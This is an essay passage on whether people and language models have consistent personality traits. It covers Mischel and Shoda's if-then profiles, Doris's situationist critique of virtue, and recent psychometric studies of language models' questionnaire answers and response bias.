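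Rare events have little influence on a taxonomy. When Sherman and his colleagues sorted their students' 810 situations into types, about 36 per cent were social occasions and a third were schoolwork, while only 3 per cent were clearly unpleasant. A sample like this describes everyday life well but contains little information about how people distinguish one kind of humiliation or danger from another. Many of the patterns that interest psychologists occur in humiliating or dangerous situations.

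The camp study is a test case because its two features were valence and the type of partner. DIAMONDS covers valence fairly well, but none of its eight dimensions records who the other person is. A warning from a counsellor and a threat from another child might both score high on Adversity and Negativity, so we could easily treat them as the same kind of situation. A boy who reacts badly only to warnings from adults would then appear inconsistent. The power dimension of the Situational Interdependence Scale or the original Riverside statements, one of which concerns power, might separate the two events.

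Even if we combined all 43 dimensions, we would miss some people's active features. A man who becomes tense whenever somebody raises their voice, even in fun, may behave differently at two parties with the same scores on every dimension. We could add loud voices to the list, but then we would be describing him partly in terms we don't use for everyone else.

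## When redrawing situations explains consistency and when it assumes it

A researcher who can keep adding features to the description of a situation can make anybody look consistent. Suppose we replaced a boy's record of honest and dishonest acts with coin tosses. We could still call the occasions that came up heads one kind of situation for him and the rest another, and his behaviour would be perfectly consistent within each kind. If two situations count as the same for a person whenever he responds to them in the same way, everybody is consistent by definition.

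In a review of Christian Miller's *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014), Doris and Spino give the example of a person who performs the acts a, d, g, h, j, p, p, f, a. His behaviour is consistent with a disposition to produce exactly that sequence, but we learn almost nothing about him by saying so.

*Principles of Situation Research* (Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder, 2015) gives a related warning, the circularity principle. Researchers often define or measure a situation through the people in it, for example by how they perceive it, feel or act. To the extent that they do, the situation can't explain those same perceptions, feelings and acts. If we call a meeting stressful only because Anna was tense in it, we can't then say that she was tense because the meeting was stressful.

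The charge of circularity is serious for Mischel and Shoda because they define psychological situations by features that affect the individual's response. But defining something by its effects is not circular in itself. We define poisons by their effects too, and we can still discover that a substance is poisonous, identify it by its chemistry and predict what will happen to the next person who swallows it. The explanation becomes circular when we can recognise the cause only by its effect.

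Mischel and Shoda can also point out that the camp researchers took their features from interviews before they scored the behaviour, and that the profiles could have been unstable, as the whining profiles more or less were across the three negative situations.

Mischel and Shoda sensibly warn against defining situations by features that are trivial to the people observed. But this lets a researcher who finds unstable profiles always blame the choice of features, so the claim that people are stable across some set of features is very hard to refute. We can only test the claim that a particular set yields stable profiles.

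### Three tests

A redrawn set of situations should pass three tests before we use it to explain anything.

1. The researcher identifies the features without using the behaviour that they will explain.
2. The features predict behaviour in new situations.
3. There are fewer features than situations.

The first test allows many sources of information, such as interviews, outsiders' ratings or behaviour on other occasions. Krahé's anxiety studies pass it in one respect, because she took separate measures of how similar each person found the situations and how similarly that person behaved in them. The studies tested her proposal to redefine consistency as the degree to which the two vary together. That correlation can be zero, so people can lack consistency under her definition.

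The second test requires more than a stable profile. The camp researchers compared new occasions of the same five kinds of event, so a child who had learned a separate habit for each kind would also have had a stable profile. Their finding that consistency rose with the number of features two kinds of event shared comes closer to meeting the test, because it concerns what carries over from one kind to another.

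The third test is needed because a researcher with as many features as situations can give each situation its own feature. Such a description fits any behaviour perfectly but cannot predict what the person will do in a new situation.

### A list of responses and a rule

Mischel and Shoda's simulated world had 15 situations, one for each pair of six features. We could describe somebody's behaviour there with a list of 15 separate responses. Or we could use an additive rule, which has one number for each feature and adds the two that apply:

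behaviour with features i and j = bᵢ + bⱼ

Suppose the six features concern a boy's anger, which we score so that 0 is the average for his camp. We observe him in six of the 15 situations. The numbers are invented and free of error.

| Features present | Anger |
|---|---|
| An adult corrects him, other children watch | 7 |
| An adult corrects him, he is losing a game | 6 |
| Other children watch, he is losing a game | 5 |
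| He is tired, it is raining | 1 |
| He is tired, his best friend is there | 0 |
| It is raining, his best friend is there | −1 |

The first two scores both include the effect of being corrected, and the third is the sum of their other effects. So 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 is twice the effect of being corrected, which is 4. The same method gives 3 for being watched, 2 for losing, 1 for being tired, −1 for his friend being present and 0 for rain, which is therefore an inactive feature for him.

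We haven't tested the rule yet, because six numbers would have fitted any six scores in this table. We can test it on the nine situations we haven't observed. The rule predicts 5 when an adult corrects him and he is tired, 3 when an adult corrects him in front of his friend, and 1 when he is losing and his friend is there. The list has no scores for the nine situations, so the most we could do with it is guess his average so far, 3, for each.

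The rule also excludes many patterns. Being tired must add two points compared with having his friend there, whether he is being corrected, watched or beaten at a game. If it adds two points in one case and subtracts three in another, the rule is wrong. The list could be shown to be wrong only if he behaved differently when the same situation recurred. If he went through all 15 situations again a month later, the list and a correct rule would predict the same profile, so we can't tell from high profile stability which of them describes him.

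In real people, the effects of a situation's features may not be additive. Teasing might bother a boy only when he has an audience. The two features then interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Features also interacted in the simulated people, because their mental units switched on only when the combined input passed a threshold.

Person 1, whose weights Mischel and Shoda published, shows how much this matters. The best additive rule for his 15 noise-free responses accounts for about 85 per cent of their variance. If we leave out each situation in turn, fit the rule to the other 14 and predict the missing response, the typical error is .43, compared with .71 for guessing the average of the other 14. So the rule describes a real pattern in his responses, though a weaker one than the 85 per cent suggests. Its largest error is for the situation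 that combines features 3 and 6, where it predicts .87 and he scores 1.82.

We could add a number for the special effect of each pair of features. But there are 15 pairs, one for each situation, so the improved rule would again be a list. To test interactions, we need more situations, with each pair appearing in several of them. If each situation had three features, there would be 20 situations and each pair would appear in four. We could then estimate a pair's special effect from some of those four and check it in the others. The network itself had 28 weights, so even these 20 situations would not be enough to recover it.

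### Local traits and broad traits

Whether a stable if-then profile is a trait depends on how broad a trait has to be. A boy who reliably shouts when an adult warns him has a lasting tendency, and nobody in the dispute denies that such tendencies exist. Philosophers have mostly argued about broad traits, such as honesty and compassion, because these are central to virtue ethics.

John Doris is the best-known critic of broad character. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), he ties traits to a conditional. If a person has a trait, that person will show the relevant behaviour in the relevant conditions with a probability markedly above chance. The evidence must include situations that make the behaviour difficult, since being sociable where nearly everyone is sociable tells us little. He gives the name "globalism" to a view that combines three claims:

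- people show their traits across very different situations (consistency)
- they show them repeatedly in similar situations (stability)
- good traits tend to occur with other good traits, and bad with bad (evaluative integration).

Doris accepts that stability is common but denies that consistency is. He replaces broad traits with "local" ones, which hold only in a narrow kind of situation. On this view, one child in the old honesty studies might have been honest in arithmetic tests and another honest in games, but none was honest or dishonest in general. A person's if-then profile would be a collection of local traits, much like the list of 15 responses.

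The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the experiments that Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, relied on. In one, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. In another, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those beside a stranger who did nothing. Doris and Harman argue that a compassionate person's help would not depend on finding a dime, which goes beyond saying that people behaved badly.

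These experiments observed each person only once, so they did not measure anyone's consistency. But if the groups were comparable, at least 84 per cent of people (88 minus 4) would have helped if they found a dime but not otherwise.

The effect in the dime study may be too large to believe. The Encyclopedia notes that the study had replication problems, although other studies have found that mood affects helping. For bystanders, it cites an analysis of 219 public conflicts caught on security cameras, in which at least one bystander intervened about 91 per cent of the time. This is much more encouraging than the laboratory result, but on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano argues that the studies most damaging to virtue, in which trivial influences seemed to control behaviour, are also among those that replicate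 worst.

The idea of local traits faces the same problem that Mischel and Shoda faced. According to a review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris is unclear about what counts as a single situation. He treats close relationships as a distinct situation in which people may be more consistent, but friends also have different moods, misunderstandings and days when one of them is in a hurry. If critics of character can subdivide situations wherever behaviour changes, they can turn any broad trait into local ones, just as defenders of character can merge situations until every inconsistency disappears. Doris can answer by fixing the boundaries in advance. If a child is described as "honest in arithmetic tests", we can predict that the child won't cheat on the next arithmetic test, and the prediction fails if the child does.

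The choice between local and broad traits also affects ordinary judgements. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* points out that if most people have only local traits, we are unlikely to be right when we call somebody honest without qualification.

### How the children saw the honesty tests

Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), argues that the evidence does not refute the existence of character traits, properly understood. He objects to how researchers counted honest and dishonest acts. In one old test, children could pocket some loose change. A child who believed in "finders keepers" might have taken it without thinking of it as stealing. In another, a child could lie to keep someone else out of trouble, and may have thought that loyalty mattered more. He concludes that a test of honesty is fair only if the child and the researcher agree about what honesty requires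 in that situation.

Rachana Kamtekar (2004) objects more broadly that the experiments treat a trait as an "isolable and nonrational disposition to manifest a given stereotypical behavior" (quoted in *Lack of character?*, 2013). On the Aristotelian view she defends, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, guided by practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. She expects a person's behaviour to be consistent relative to their own values, goals and plans. Someone could therefore look erratic to an observer while always doing what makes sense from their own point of view.

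Both arguments weaken the case against broad traits, because a low correlation between taking the change and lying for a friend may show only that the two tests measured different things. They don't show that the children were honest. To show that, we would need evidence of how each child saw the tests, and it would have to come from something other than what the child did in them. If we infer that a boy saw the coins as lost property because he took them, we are assuming the consistency we want to explain, as with the coin tosses.

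Doris and Spino raise a different difficulty, which would remain even with perfect interviews. They imagine Greg, who has "interval honesty". Each honest act exhausts him so much that he can't be honest at the next opportunity, so he is honest exactly half the time. His behaviour is completely orderly if we divide the occasions by whether he is exhausted. It could even pass the three tests above, since that single feature would predict his conduct in new places. But nobody would call him honest, because having the virtue depends on what he does when honesty is called for, however tired he feels.

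Doris and Spino allow that some virtues leave more room for the person's own view. A charitable woman can refuse to give to causes she thinks worthless. But there are limits here too, because a miser who finds every cause worthless isn't charitable. So they conclude that nominal situations still matter for virtue, since the standard comes from outside the person.

### Does CAPS support virtue?

Two defenders of Aristotelian ethics, Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell, have used CAPS to answer Doris. Snow argues in *Virtue as Social Intelligence* that the experiments Doris cites compared objectively similar situations, when they should have compared situations with similar meanings for the participants. She says people's behaviour is consistent enough across situations with similar meanings to justify attributing lasting traits to them, and that virtues are a subset of those traits.

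The camp study only partly supports this. Children's behaviour was fairly stable within each type of psychological event but did not carry over well between types, which is close to what Doris would expect. Snow's best reply is that these types are broader than they look. A girl's patience with younger children who interrupt her may not extend to adults, but it is much broader than patience in the classroom.

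Miller, in *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?* (2016), doubts that the model adds much, because he thinks it uses technical language to redescribe, and find evidence for, common-sense platitudes. We already knew that people act on their beliefs, feelings and goals, and that these depend on how they see a situation. This criticism seems right about the general model. It applies less well to the measurements made with the model, because we could not have known from common sense that the children's profiles would be much more stable for verbal aggression than for prosocial talk. Still, neither the platitudes nor the measurements are enough to defend virtue.

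Miller thinks that most people have "mixed traits", which are broad and lasting but are neither virtues nor vices. A man might help people whenever he is in a good mood and refuse whenever he is in a bad one. His helping looks inconsistent across situations where people ought to help, but consistent once we group those situations by his mood. A CAPS network could easily produce this pattern, as it could produce the behaviour of the rejection-sensitive man who is tender at one time and coercive at another. Snow can accept all this because she claims only that virtues are some of the traits such systems produce. But since these systems could also produce mixed traits, evidence for CAPS is not by itself evidence that anyone is virtuous.

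Doris and Spino also doubt that mixed traits are broad. Guilt, embarrassment, anger and many beliefs and desires may all affect whether someone helps, and the same combination may never occur twice. For example, a person might often be in a good mood, but only once because they got tenure in their first job that day.

The additive rule suggests that we can predict behaviour in a new combination of features if the features contribute more or less independently. In the example of the angry boy, all nine predicted combinations were new, but each of their features had occurred before. If features interact strongly, however, Doris and Spino are right, and we could know a great deal about a person's past without being able to predict what he would do next. How strongly they interact is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of behaviour.

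Their other worry is that a mixed trait can be revised to fit any unexpected behaviour. Sara is helpful in good moods and unhelpful in bad ones, until she starts a new job and helps her colleagues even in bad moods. We could say that she has acted out of character, or we could add "wants to make friends at work" to her trait. The addition is legitimate if it predicts something further, for example that she will also be unusually helpful when she joins a choir and knows nobody there. If we add it only to cover the new job, we give the trait another condition without predicting anything new.

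Alfano has two further objections to Snow and Russell. The first is that CAPS came from work with at-risk youth and is unlikely to ground a theory of virtue for normal adults. But a model's origin doesn't settle how widely it applies, and the Carleton students and the baseball coaches also had stable profiles. The second is that Russell describes his own theory of virtue as unfalsifiable, which is more damaging to an attempt to answer Doris with evidence.

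Many Aristotelians would avoid this part of the argument by saying that virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought. Experiments on ordinary people then can't refute their theory, but they also can't use CAPS data on such people to support it. Saying that virtue is rare also doesn't answer Doris's later complaint that an ideal of character may be of little practical use to people who lack it.

Alfano nevertheless thinks that the evidence on situations is good news for virtue. He reports that the eight DIAMONDS dimensions explain 24 to 74 per cent of the variance in people's behaviour, while the main trait dimensions explain 3 to 18 per cent. The comparison may overstate how much situations explain, since much of the evidence on DIAMONDS relies on self-report. More interestingly, he observes that all eight dimensions name things that can be reasons for acting. For example, a job that needs doing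 is a reason to work, but finding a dime in a phone booth is not a reason to pick up a stranger's papers.

This lets us look for virtue in an if-then profile. We would have to ask which features are active as well as whether the profile is stable. An honest person's statements should depend on whether they are true and whether they would mislead someone, and hardly at all on her mood or the chance of being caught. We could test this by varying each feature separately in situations new to her, and she might well fail the test.

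## The argument that inconsistent language models have no traits

People often describe language models with trait words, calling one model cautious and another agreeable, and researchers have given dozens of models personality questionnaires. The results have led to a dispute much like the one over Newcomb's boys. The case against traits in models has the same form as the old case against traits in people:

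1. If a model had a trait, it would behave consistently.
2. When researchers measure models, they find inconsistent behaviour.
3. So models have no traits.

The conclusion follows only if "consistent" means the same thing in both premises. A lasting tendency is compatible with some kinds of change and not with others, so it matters what researchers have actually found. They report at least three different findings as inconsistency:

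- a model's answers change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options
- its questionnaire answers don't match its behaviour elsewhere
- its behaviour changes with the context.

Mischel and Shoda's reply concerns which occasions we should treat as the same situation, so it applies directly only to changes of context. When a reworded question gets a different answer, the researcher was trying to ask the same thing twice, so we should doubt the question first. When questionnaire and behaviour disagree, at least one of them may be a poor measure of the trait. If a bathroom scale's reading depended on which foot we put on it first, we would stop trusting the scale without concluding that we have no weight, and inconsistent measurements of a trait likewise don't show that the model lacks it.

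Few researchers go as far as concluding that inconsistent language models have no traits. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models' questionnaire scores varied more than people's on repeated testing and were very sensitive to rewording. They propose that a model's traits are "input-driven" and distributed, unlike the fixed traits of a person. But the behaviour of a boy who shouts whenever an adult warns him is input-driven too. The argument depends on whether the same kind of input keeps having the same effect.

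### Answers that follow the scale

The best evidence on wording comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026). The artefact is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question's content. Researchers can detect it with a questionnaire that contains both forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), and reverse items, where agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool").

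Let θ be a respondent's level of the trait, b the response bias and m the midpoint of the scale. Leaving out noise, the respondent's average answers are

forward items: F = θ + b

reverse items: R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so we can solve for both:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a woman averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. Her trait level is 4 and her bias is 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, both would score 4 and look equally neurotic. On one with only reverse items, researchers would convert the model's average to 6 − 4 = 2, and it would look calm.

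Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, asking each item in a new conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The other ten were proprietary, from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families, and the researchers queried them in April and May 2026.

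If differences in neuroticism explain the answers, respondents with high averages on forward items should have low averages on reverse items. The two averages correlated at −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". In this framework, the bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents, where r is that correlation. This is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

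The researchers found the same problem in behavioural tasks. In a choice between lotteries, a respondent who likes risk should choose the riskier option whether it is labelled A or B. Across 29 scales and tasks, the more evenly an instrument mixed forward and reverse items, the less a model's answers agreed with one another (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which would suggest an excellent scale in human data. On balanced instruments, agreement was close to zero.

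This undermines many earlier reports that models have coherent personalities. It is weaker evidence that they have no traits, because the percentages describe differences between models. If every model were equally calm, neuroticism would explain none of the variance between them and bias could explain all of it, but they would still share the trait of calmness. Meyer and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that most models were also near the midpoint of each trait. But the median model in their panel had only 7.5 billion parameters, and the proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones (.23 against .48). The average human profile had a bias of .09, but averaging thousands of people cancels out biases in opposite directions, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models.

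The bias is also a form of consistency, since its direction and size were stable within each model, especially among questionnaires of the same type. We could write it as an if-then rule: if the question has a numbered scale, this model picks a high number. The rule passes the tests from the previous section fairly well, because the researchers knew which items were reversed before they saw any answers, and the rule predicts answers to new items. But it only describes how the model uses scales and gives no information about neuroticism.

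To defend neuroticism in the same way, we would have to show that a change of wording alters something relevant to worrying, such as whether the item describes mild unease or panic. We would then have to predict how the model answers new items that differ in the same respect. That might work for some rewordings, but probably not for the order of the options, which has nothing to do with worrying.

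Meyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding too quickly that models lack dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life, so a better instrument might detect stable differences that these questionnaires can't.

### Questionnaire answers and responses to users

Even a questionnaire with no response bias might predict little about how a model treats its users. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire results with how they treat users. It tested eight open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The questionnaires covered the Big Five and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

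To measure behaviour, they used 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, each with five possible responses written in advance. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely each response matched their own thinking and had also completed questionnaires. If agreeable people tended to identify with a response, for example, it counted as agreeable. Song and colleagues then calculated each model's probability of producing each response, and averaged the log probabilities for each trait and value. They ranked these averages to get a profile they could compare with the model's questionnaire profile.

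| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Longer questionnaire and response probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and response probabilities | .28 | .11 |

The figures are rank correlations averaged over the eight models, and they varied widely between models. For the longer Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was .90 in the largest Qwen 3 model and −.50 in the larger Gemma model, though such extreme values can easily arise by chance with only five traits to rank.

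On the longer Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 9 per cent when the items were grouped at random. For the response probabilities, grouping the items by trait explained no more of the variance than grouping them at random.

One explanation is that it is too obvious what the questionnaires measure. The item "has a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, whereas a request about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend does not. The models could usually identify what a questionnaire item measured, but almost never what a response to a user measured. When the researchers disguised the Big Five items, for example by replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", the 49 per cent fell to 24 per cent. The effect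 on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

The probability a model assigns to a response that somebody else wrote is an odd measure of its behaviour, because it also depends on style and phrasing. A model might reliably give agreeable advice in its own words and still assign a low probability to the agreeable response on the list. But the measure isn't just noise. When Song and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, much the same values rose or fell in the response probabilities from one pair of models to the next, although different values rose or fell in the questionnaires.

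Song and colleagues cite other studies that found similar gaps by different methods, including one by Han and colleagues that used behavioural tasks. Such gaps are a reason not to infer how a model will behave from how it describes itself. They are evidence against traits only if the questionnaire measured the trait well, and the work on response bias gives us reason to doubt that it did.

Classifying situations differently could explain the gap. Perhaps models respond one way when a question makes the trait obvious and another way when it doesn't, and the questionnaires contain only questions that make it obvious. The disguised items support this for the Big Five. A stronger test would add the missing cue to ordinary requests, for instance by having the user say that the dilemma is about forgiveness, and check whether the model's advice moved towards its questionnaire profile. If it did,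 the mismatch would be part of a stable pattern; otherwise, it would remain unexplained.

### Recognising a model by its answers

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict the argument against traits. They gave seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, to nine models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered every item five times in Chinese and five times in English.

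A statistical classifier could identify the model from its answers about 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. When the classifier was trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other, its best results were 73 and 78 per cent. The pattern of missing answers alone identified the model at least two thirds of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave no valid answer to 38 per cent of items after five attempts, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

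Shao and colleagues call these patterns behavioural signatures, meaning sets of questionnaire answers and non-answers all given in much the same situation, whereas Mischel and Shoda used the term for stable if-then profiles. The closest thing to an if-then pattern here is the effect of language. In Chinese, the models generally scored higher on loyalty and respect for authority, and lower on fairness.

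A model can also be recognisable without having traits in the usual sense. A model that answered 4 to every question would be easy to recognise. The repetitions are also a less demanding test of consistency than they would be for a person. A person who takes a test again after six months has had new experiences and forgotten most of the old answers. The models answered the same questions within about a week, each in a separate conversation, so little could differ between repetitions except the randomness in how a model picks its words.

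Still, premise 2 needs qualification. These models were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same. Most of them also scored above the midpoint on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, which fits the possibility that widely used models share traits that comparisons between them would miss.

### Telling a model that it is in a bar

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the context in *PTCBENCH*. They collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent systems, programs that wrap a model in further instructions and tools. Each system completed a Big Five questionnaire, read that it had been in a certain place "for a while" and was going through a certain life event, then completed the questionnaire again. The places were a bar, a restaurant, a campus, home, a vehicle and work. The events were the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage,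 graduation and unemployment.

The places are nominal situations, like "playground" and "dining hall". The life events come closer to psychological situations, since nearly everyone expects a divorce to be painful.

The researchers report the following changes, on scales with a maximum of 60.

| System | Places | Life events |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up by as much as 10 | Extraversion up by as much as 9.3 with a new relationship or marriage |
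| Claude Sonnet 4 | Increases of over 7 in a bar | Divorce: conscientiousness and agreeableness down by over 12, neuroticism up by over 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conscientiousness down by about 2, neuroticism up by as much as 5 | Divorce: extraversion down by 10.3, neuroticism up by 11.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Similar to GPT-4o-mini | Neuroticism up by as much as 17.9 |
| CAMEL (agent) | Conscientiousness and extraversion down by 4 to 6 | Milder changes in the same direction after negative events |
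| AutoGen (agent) | Conscientiousness down by nearly 20 | Unemployment and graduation: conscientiousness down by 16 to 18 |

Both agent systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. Its conscientiousness score fell by about 2 points when the model ran on its own and by nearly 20 inside AutoGen, which suggests that the surrounding software affected the score more than the bar did.

Large changes like these don't in themselves lower cross-situational consistency. If a divorce raised every model's neuroticism by the same 12 points, consistency would be perfect.

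The cause of the change in scores is also unclear. Unlike the first prompt, the second told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation, said that the place and the event "might subtly influence" its thoughts, and listed its earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. A model that changed its answers may just have been following instructions. Comparing the bar prompt with an equally elaborate prompt about an unremarkable place would have helped to separate the effect of the bar from that of being told to react.

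### The comparison with people

Yu and colleagues conclude that models often react to life events more than ten times as strongly as people do. They divide the change in average score by a standard deviation, but the comparison is flawed because the standard deviation measures different things in the two cases. In human studies it reflects how much people differ from one another, while for a single model it reflects how much repeated runs differ, which is usually very little. If a score rises by 4 points, the effect is .5 when people typically differ by 8 points, but 10 when a model's runs typically differ by .4 points. This presumably explains how Gemini's extraversion could fall by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce.

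A more serious problem is that, in the January 2026 version of the paper, all 60 estimated effects of life events for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b equal the human estimates multiplied by a constant for each trait. For openness, the constant is 1.3 for Claude and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-120b. The human effect of marriage on openness is −.175, and the two models' effects are −.228 and −.263. Independent measurements would not match like this, and the paper doesn't explain it. The text also describes a large rise in Claude's neuroticism after a divorce, but the estimate is a slight fall. These estimates should not count as evidence about either model.

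For places, by contrast, the human coefficients are larger than the models'. The average human coefficient for being in a bar is .795, while those of the four models range from .016 to .034. Every model's coefficient for every trait and place is smaller than its standard error, so these estimates show no detectable effect, though the text reports changes of up to 10 points. All 30 of GPT-OSS-120b's standard errors are identical to Gemini's, which again suggests that they don't come from separate measurements. Even if the numbers were sound, they would compare how people acted in places they had gone to with how models responded to reading about places.

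That difference limits what any study of this kind can show. When a person walks into a bar, the label "bar" stands for many things that a researcher may not have recorded, such as friends, noise, alcohol and strangers who start conversations. When a prompt tells a model that it is in a bar, the model has only the word and whatever its training has linked to it. Its answers may predict how a person in a bar would answer, in which case the questionnaire measures what the model has learned about bars. To give the model something to respond to, the prompt would have to include some of what happens in a bar, such as a stranger's remark, and the researcher would have to record the reply.

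### The life events, regrouped

The results for GPT-4o-mini don't have the duplicated figures, although errors elsewhere in the paper are a reason for caution. These are the model's changes in standard deviations, which also show the effect redrawing can have.

| Life event | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | −1.76 | −1.68 | −1.26 | 2.27 |
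| Unemployment | −1.73 | −1.46 | −.66 | 1.83 |
| Birth of a child | .01 | .50 | .15 | .70 |
| New relationship | −.03 | .69 | .24 | .22 |
| Marriage | .18 | .70 | .32 | .14 |
| Graduation | .18 | .71 | .22 | .10 |

If we treat the six events as separate situations, as their labels suggest, the model's personality seems to depend on which one we mention. But if we group them by valence, the two unpleasant events have nearly the same large effects, and the four pleasant ones have small effects that chance could explain. Valence is one of the two features that people at the summer camp used to describe what set a child off, so we are not inventing it to suit these results.

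But only two of the events are unpleasant, and the prompts invited the model to react. To test the pattern, we would choose new events, perhaps a burglary and a promotion, and predict the changes before running the model. We would also want to measure behaviour other than the model's descriptions of itself.

### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old for this field, and a result about one version of a model may not hold for later versions. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including the newest in any of these studies. Personality scores were very stable across repeated runs, while scores for anxiety and depression varied most. The study measured variation as a percentage of the average, which may explain part of this difference, since a change from 1 point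 to 2 on a depression scale counts as a doubling.

In a smaller part of the study, 15 volunteers gave the same questionnaires to the chat applications they normally used, which ran models including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These applications can remember earlier conversations, so a model's answers might partly reflect its user. Like most of the evidence so far, the results are self-descriptions, so they can show whether a newer model describes itself the same way twice, but not whether its behaviour matches that description.

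## If-then profiles measured in language models

An if-then profile compares one individual's behaviour across several situations. With people, the individual is usually easy to identify. A woman who sells televisions by day and chats with friends in the evening is the same person in both situations. When a language model is prompted to act as a salesperson, it is less obvious what has stayed the same.

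### What counts as the individual

There are at least three candidates:

- the trained network, whose parameters are the same in every conversation
- the network together with its instructions, such as an online shop's assistant
- the character that the instructions tell the network to play.

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with a second copy of itself. The instructions made the first copy a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. They also told it to be high in one of the Big Five traits or gave it no personality, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. Each combination produced 20 conversations per language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality expressed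 in the first copy's lines.

If the individual is the trained network, this study has only one individual, and everything in the prompt belongs to its situation. Without any assigned trait, GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious and less open when buying or selling than when chatting. Most models, and most people, probably sound more businesslike when buying or selling, and the study has no other networks to compare GPT-5.2 with, so we can't tell whether its pattern is distinctive.

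If the individual is defined as the network together with its instructions, each assigned personality counts as a separate individual and the roles are situations. The researchers could then divide the variance in the ratings as the studies of people do. Each row below compares an agent told to be high in the trait with one told nothing about personality, in English and with no style specified.

| Trait | Assigned trait | Role | Interaction |
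|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .25 | .42 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .17 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .25 | .00 |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .08 | .02 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .03 | .01 |

The instruction to be extraverted raised the rating by about the same amount in every role, so it changed the elevation of the profile but not its shape. The effect of the instruction to be conscientious depended on the role, so it changed the shape as well. These profiles recur over 20 conversations, but a developer could change them by editing a line of the prompt. The neuroticism figures are harder to interpret because, when the researchers compared styles, the agents told to be neurotic always received the highest possible rating, so their ratings could not show a profile.

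If the individual is the character, the role is part of who it is. The situations are then events in the conversation, such as a customer's complaint, which the study did not vary systematically. A stable profile would show that the network portrays its salesperson consistently, but not that the network itself has the salesperson's traits, just as a novelist can give a bad-tempered character a stable profile without being bad-tempered herself.

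People who ask whether a model has traits are usually asking about the network. To show that a profile belongs to the network, we would have to find it under many different instructions. A shop about to deploy an assistant only needs to know how it behaves under the shop's own instructions, so a profile that depends on those instructions is still useful.

### Twenty behaviours in four registers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, treated the network as the individual and recorded its choices instead of an impression of its personality. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 3,200 scenarios, each with two options, covering 20 behaviours such as keeping things organised, taking financial risks and giving in to pressure. In one scenario, about thirty spice jars are jumbled in a kitchen cabinet, and the model can rummage for what it needs or arrange the jars alphabetically.

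The scenarios came in four registers, or roles that a prompt gives the model: choosing for itself, advising a user on everyday life, recommending how to handle a task, and carrying out the task. Each behaviour had 40 scenarios in each register.

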